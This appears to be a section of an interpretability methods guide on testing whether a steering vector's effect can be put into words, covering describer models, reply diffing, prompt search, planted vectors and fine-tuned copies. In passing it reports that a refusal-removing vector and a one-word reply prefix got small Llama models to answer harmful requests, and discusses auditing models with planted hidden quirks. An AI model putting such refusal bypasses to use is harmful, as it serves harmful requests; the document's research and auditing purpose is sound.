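Using the same strength for every vector can also mislead. Szablewski and colleagues steered each model with the average difference between its activations and the original model's, at the highest strength that kept the replies coherent. In an informal test, they instead used one strength for all models with the same quirk. Using the lowest of the models' individual strengths tended to reduce the high scores for identifying the quirk, and using the highest did not raise the low scores. The best layer also varied, with the middle layer revealing the Italian-food preference best and later layers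 revealing the submarine habit best. An experimenter who varies strength at only one layer may therefore mistake a poor choice of layer for a poor choice of strength.

### A second describer

A second describer helps most when it works from different evidence than the first. If the first was the steered model, the second could be an activation reader or an outside model. Two describers with similar training will probably miss the same things.

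Planted vectors show how much the second describer adds. Suppose the steered model names 15 of 50 planted vectors and an activation reader names 40. If their failures were independent, both would miss about 35 × 10 / 50 = 7 vectors, and a joint failure on the unknown vector would multiply the odds that no description exists by 50 / 7, or about 7. But if the steered model missed all 10 vectors that the reader missed, the factor would be 50 / 10 = 5, the same as for the reader alone. The joint failures need to be counted because multiplying the two describers' separate factors assumes that their failures are independent.

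More describers also produce more candidate descriptions, and the highest of 20 noisy scores will be too high by chance. The experimenter should pick the best description using one set of questions and report its score on another.

### An outside model that compares the replies

Methods for comparing two language models also work for comparing a model with its steered version. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects one reply from each model to each of 1,000 prompts taken from real conversations. Another language model lists the qualitative differences between the two replies to each prompt. The method then groups similar differences, summarises each group as a hypothesis, and assigns the hypothesis to the model that showed the property in most of the group's examples. Comparing many pairs of replies makes a one-off difference less likely to end up in the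 description, and assigning each hypothesis by majority guards against getting the direction of the effect backwards.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a baseline in which a language model looks for properties that one model's reply has and the replies of several other models all lack. It also estimates how much more often the property appears. For a steering vector v, the other replies could come from the same model steered with random and planted vectors. Any property that remains would then be specific to v rather than a general effect of steering.

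The describer must not be able to guess the answer from material unrelated to the vector. Szablewski and colleagues gave an investigator model steered and unsteered replies to 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks, without telling it what to look for, and a second model graded its hypothesis from 1 to 5. They then repeated this with only the unsteered replies. The investigator still did fairly well on some of the submarine models, so they excluded those models from their main results.

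In further runs at one layer, it did about as well with half the replies, or with only the steered replies. This result may not hold for styles and habits, because a submarine in a bedtime story is conspicuous without a comparison, while a small change in sentence length probably would not be.

An outside model can also find the expected difference and miss others. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) uses a judge model to rate steered and unsteered answers on several features of how they are written and to give reasons for its ratings. In one example, the model being steered had to choose between a holiday now and one after a year's wait. It chose to go now without steering and to wait with steering. The judge also noted that the unsteered answer explained the trade-off, while the steered answer just stated a preference. "Prefers to wait" would be a correct description, but it doesn't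 mention that the steered answer lacks a justification. It is therefore worth asking the outside model separately about content, tone, structure and reasoning.

### Worked examples in place of a description

In the worked-examples control, the experimenter puts several questions and their steered replies into the unsteered model's prompt, adds a new question, and scores the answer for the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, a prompt can produce it without steering. There may still be no understandable wording for it, because twenty steered replies might convey a rhythm of prose that no sentence captures.

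Mishra and colleagues tried this with 1 to 64 examples for a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. When they asked a small Llama model for a hacking program, it refused with up to 16 examples and stopped refusing with 32. With 64, it instead described a social media program to promote a secure network. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of standard refusals, so an answer like this would pass. The measure of success must therefore test for the target behaviour, not just the absence of ordinary behaviour.

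The control uses the same number of examples with unsteered replies, since examples of any kind can change the length and format of an answer. The experimenter should also test examples from planted vectors, since a small model such as Gemma may fail to copy a behaviour that a stronger model can copy.

### Automated prompt search

A search program proposes many texts and keeps those that score best. One way to score them is to measure how much each text raises the probability of the steered replies. If y_i is the steered reply to question x_i, and p is the unsteered model's probability, a candidate text c scores

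S(c) = Σ_i [log p(y_i | c, x_i) − log p(y_i | x_i)]

This doesn't require a name for the target, but it rewards everything that makes the replies more predictable, including formatting. A generic text can therefore score highest, as sometimes happened in Hu and colleagues' search.

A search can also find a prompt that scores well without describing the vector. Mishra and colleagues used GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises a prompt to improve its score, to look for a prompt whose replies matched the steered ones. It produced one that quoted the opening of the steered reply, with an instruction to continue in that style. The model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, refused. If it had complied, the prompt would have worked only for that question. The final score should therefore come from questions the search did not use.

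Another preliminary experiment used up to 15 trainable vectors instead of words before the question. These vectors can take values that no real token has, but they also failed to reproduce the steered replies. In one case, the real tokens closest to the best vectors spelled a meaningless Czech phrase, and the model gave its ordinary refusal. Because trainable vectors are more flexible than words, their failure is somewhat stronger evidence than a failed text search, but it may only mean that the training did not find a solution.

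The most useful comparison is to run the same search, with the same budget, on replies steered with planted vectors, whose descriptions the experimenter already knows. If the search can't recover those descriptions, its failure on the unknown vector is only weak evidence about that vector.

### One working text against many failed ones

If one understandable text makes the unsteered model produce the target behaviour on new questions, the target can be described in words, however many other texts failed. Someone should still read the replies, because a text can score well by producing a different behaviour, as the wrong-answer description did.

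A failed search only limits how common working texts can be. Suppose that a share q of the texts a search might propose would work, and that the search draws N of them independently. The chance that all of them fail is

(1 − q)^N

If a fraction q of the texts a search proposes would work, the chance that N independent draws all fail is (1 − q)ᴺ, which falls below 5 percent once q exceeds about 3 / N. After 1,000 failures, the experimenter can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of such texts work. But this limit applies only to texts like those the search proposes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. A search of short English instructions provides no evidence about long ones. Real searches also build on their best earlier attempts, so their draws are not independent and the formula is only a rough guide.

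The result can depend heavily on which text and model an experimenter tests. Mishra and colleagues also made models begin their replies with one ordinary word. In the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this raised the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse from 16 to 96 percent, close to the 98 percent achieved by steering. In another Llama model, trained to withstand attacks on its activations, the share was 0 percent with the added word and 91 percent with steering. Someone who tested only the second model would have found that steering produced a behaviour this text did not, even though "answers requests it would normally refuse" describes that behaviour well. A text's failure to produce a behaviour therefore doesn't show that words can't describe it, because the model may just not follow the text.

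### Describing the parts one by one

To test whether v has several effects, the experimenter splits it into parts, steers with each part, and describes each one. The experimenter then adds the descriptions to the prompt one at a time and checks whether they close more of the gap.

The parts must first add up to a vector that still steers the model. Mayne and colleagues cite earlier studies in which vectors rebuilt from sparse autoencoder directions often lost their effect, for instance on translation from English to Spanish. If the rebuilt vector doesn't steer the model, descriptions of its parts don't explain the original vector's effect. Mayne and colleagues also cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which removing directions that seemed irrelevant sometimes improved steering, so the unlabelled remainder may work against the target. The experimenter can also decompose a vector of zeros and discard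 any directions that appear in both its decomposition and v's. Another control is to split v at random into the same number of pieces. If the random pieces are just as easy to describe, the decomposition has not isolated the effects.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that an intervention along a single direction cannot represent some complex instructions. A longer description, such as a list of five instructions, may therefore raise the target score while adding behaviour that the steered model never shows, so the judge should check for additions as well as omissions.

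### A line-up against near-miss rivals

A line-up tests whether the description is precise enough. The experimenter writes alternative descriptions that each change one detail, such as "answers in exactly two sentences" instead of "answers in exactly one sentence". A judge then reads new replies from the steered model and picks the description that fits them best.

What a description's win shows depends on the rival descriptions it beat. Denamganaï compares this to a game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out. If the other objects are arbitrary, a coarse message is enough, but if they differ from the target in only one detail, the message has to include that detail. The rivals should also be as specific as the description. A vague rival such as "changes the reply" is true of nearly every steering vector, so a judge who looks only for errors would almost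 never reject it.

A describer that is shown replies from the rival vectors can mention what sets the target apart, and will probably win more often. But a description such as "shorter than the others" leaves out what the vectors have in common and is useless as an instruction, so the winning description should also go through the plug-in test.

Line-ups need more comparisons than the 35 in Denamganaï's near-miss experiment. An experimenter would need about 190 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rate of 60 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. When a natural language autoencoder wrote the description, the judge should use the steered replies instead of the reconstruction score that Šekrst and Geld criticise.

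### Fine-tuning on steered replies

The experimenter can also have a model without the vector do the describing. The steered model answers many ordinary questions, and the experimenter trains a fresh copy of the unsteered model to give the same answers, then asks the copy to describe its own behaviour. For comparison, the experimenter asks the same of a second copy trained on unsteered answers. A third copy, trained on answers steered with a planted vector, shows whether the procedure can work at all.

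This control is weak if the copy itself learns to add a nearly constant vector, as Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. The copy is then another steered model, so its failure to describe itself adds little evidence to the first failure. To check for this, the experimenter can record how the copy's activations differ from the original model's on unrelated texts. If the differences all point in about the same direction, the copy is adding a constant vector, and comparing that direction with v shows whether the two match. A success is still informative, because any description that passes the plug-in test counts, however the copy produced it.

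Subliminal learning is a further complication, since a copy of the same model may pick up traits that are not visible in the replies it is trained on. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this by training students from a different base model on their quirky models' replies. The students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but activation oracles identified the quirks only 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent for the directly trained models. They suggest that one reason is that artificial training data leaves a stylistic trace in a model's activations, which students don't inherit. They did not ask the students to describe themselves, so it isn't clear whether self-reports would also get worse. But when a reader such as an activation oracle fails on a fine-tuned copy, that is weak evidence that the behaviour is hard to describe.

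### An order of tests by cost

The cheapest controls need only generated text, and they often settle the matter:

1. Read the steered and unsteered replies, measure the length of v, and run the strength sweep and the random vectors. With 50 questions, a sweep of seven strengths takes 350 replies and 19 random vectors take 950.
2. Have an outside model compare the replies, and ask the original describer open-ended follow-up questions.
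3. Build at least ten planted vectors, test the describer on them, and put their correct descriptions through the plug-in test. This should come before any claim that the describer's failure is informative.
4. Try worked examples, a line-up, and a second describer if a trained one exists for the model. Training a new activation reader costs far more.
5. Split the vector into parts if the replies suggest several effects.
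6. Run a prompt search, first on planted vectors and then on the unknown one.
7. Fine-tune copies on steered replies.

An experimenter who only needs a working description can stop at the first one that passes on new questions. Claiming that the target is ineffable requires running every control. Precise measurements also add work at each step. For each model and layer, Szablewski and colleagues generated 3,840 replies, 80 hypotheses and 240 grades.

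### A worked diagnosis with invented numbers

Suppose that an optimisation process has produced a vector without a label. A judge who has seen a sample of steered replies rates from 1 to 10 how closely new replies resemble them. The unsteered model scores 1.4 and the steered model 8.2. When asked about itself, the steered model says that it "answers carefully". With that description in its prompt, the unsteered model scores 2.8, so the description closes

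(2.8 − 1.4) / (8.2 − 1.4) = 1.4 / 6.8 ≈ 21%

of the gap. The steered replies are nearly as coherent as the unsteered ones, and none of 19 random vectors scores above 2.0, so disruption is an unlikely cause. Asked what a careful answer contains, the steered model says that it checks its facts. That raises the score only to 2.9, or 22 percent.

An outside model then compares 200 pairs of replies and reports that the steered model puts a warning before each step of its instructions. This description scores 6.1 and closes 69 percent of the gap. The outside model also reports that, less often, the steered model ends with a question to the user. With both descriptions in the prompt, the unsteered model scores 7.7, which closes 93 percent of the gap. The steered model can name only three of ten planted habits, but the correct descriptions of all ten close 95 percent of their gaps on average, so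 93 percent is about as high as the test allows.

Two explanations apply here. The steered model was poor at writing descriptions, and replacing it recovered 48 percentage points. The vector also had a second effect, which accounted for another 24 points. The split between the two depends partly on the order in which the experimenter added the descriptions.

The same 21 percent could have led to other verdicts. All the numbers below are invented too.

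| Later results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At half strength, the steered model scores 6.0 and the unsteered model with "answers carefully" scores 5.2, which closes 83% of the gap | The strength was too high |
| After open-ended questions, the steered model itself mentions the warnings and the final question, and this closes 94% | The description was too coarse |
| The two-part description closes 90% at half strength but 55% at full strength, where many replies repeat themselves | Several effects, and activations outside the normal range |
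| Random vectors of the same length score 7.9 on average | The disruption causes the behaviour, and the direction hardly matters |
| Correct descriptions of planted vectors close only 25% | No verdict, because the unsteered model cannot follow such descriptions |
| Planted vectors pass every test, but no description from four describers or from 1,000 searched texts closes more than 35%. Twenty worked examples close 88% | A working prompt exists, but understandable wording is still missing |
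| The same, except that the examples also close only 30% | A candidate for an ineffable target |

If all 1,000 texts fail, working texts probably make up no more than roughly 0.3 percent of those the search would propose. The experimenter can strengthen the claim by searching with longer texts and a stronger model, or by publishing the steered replies so others can try to describe them.
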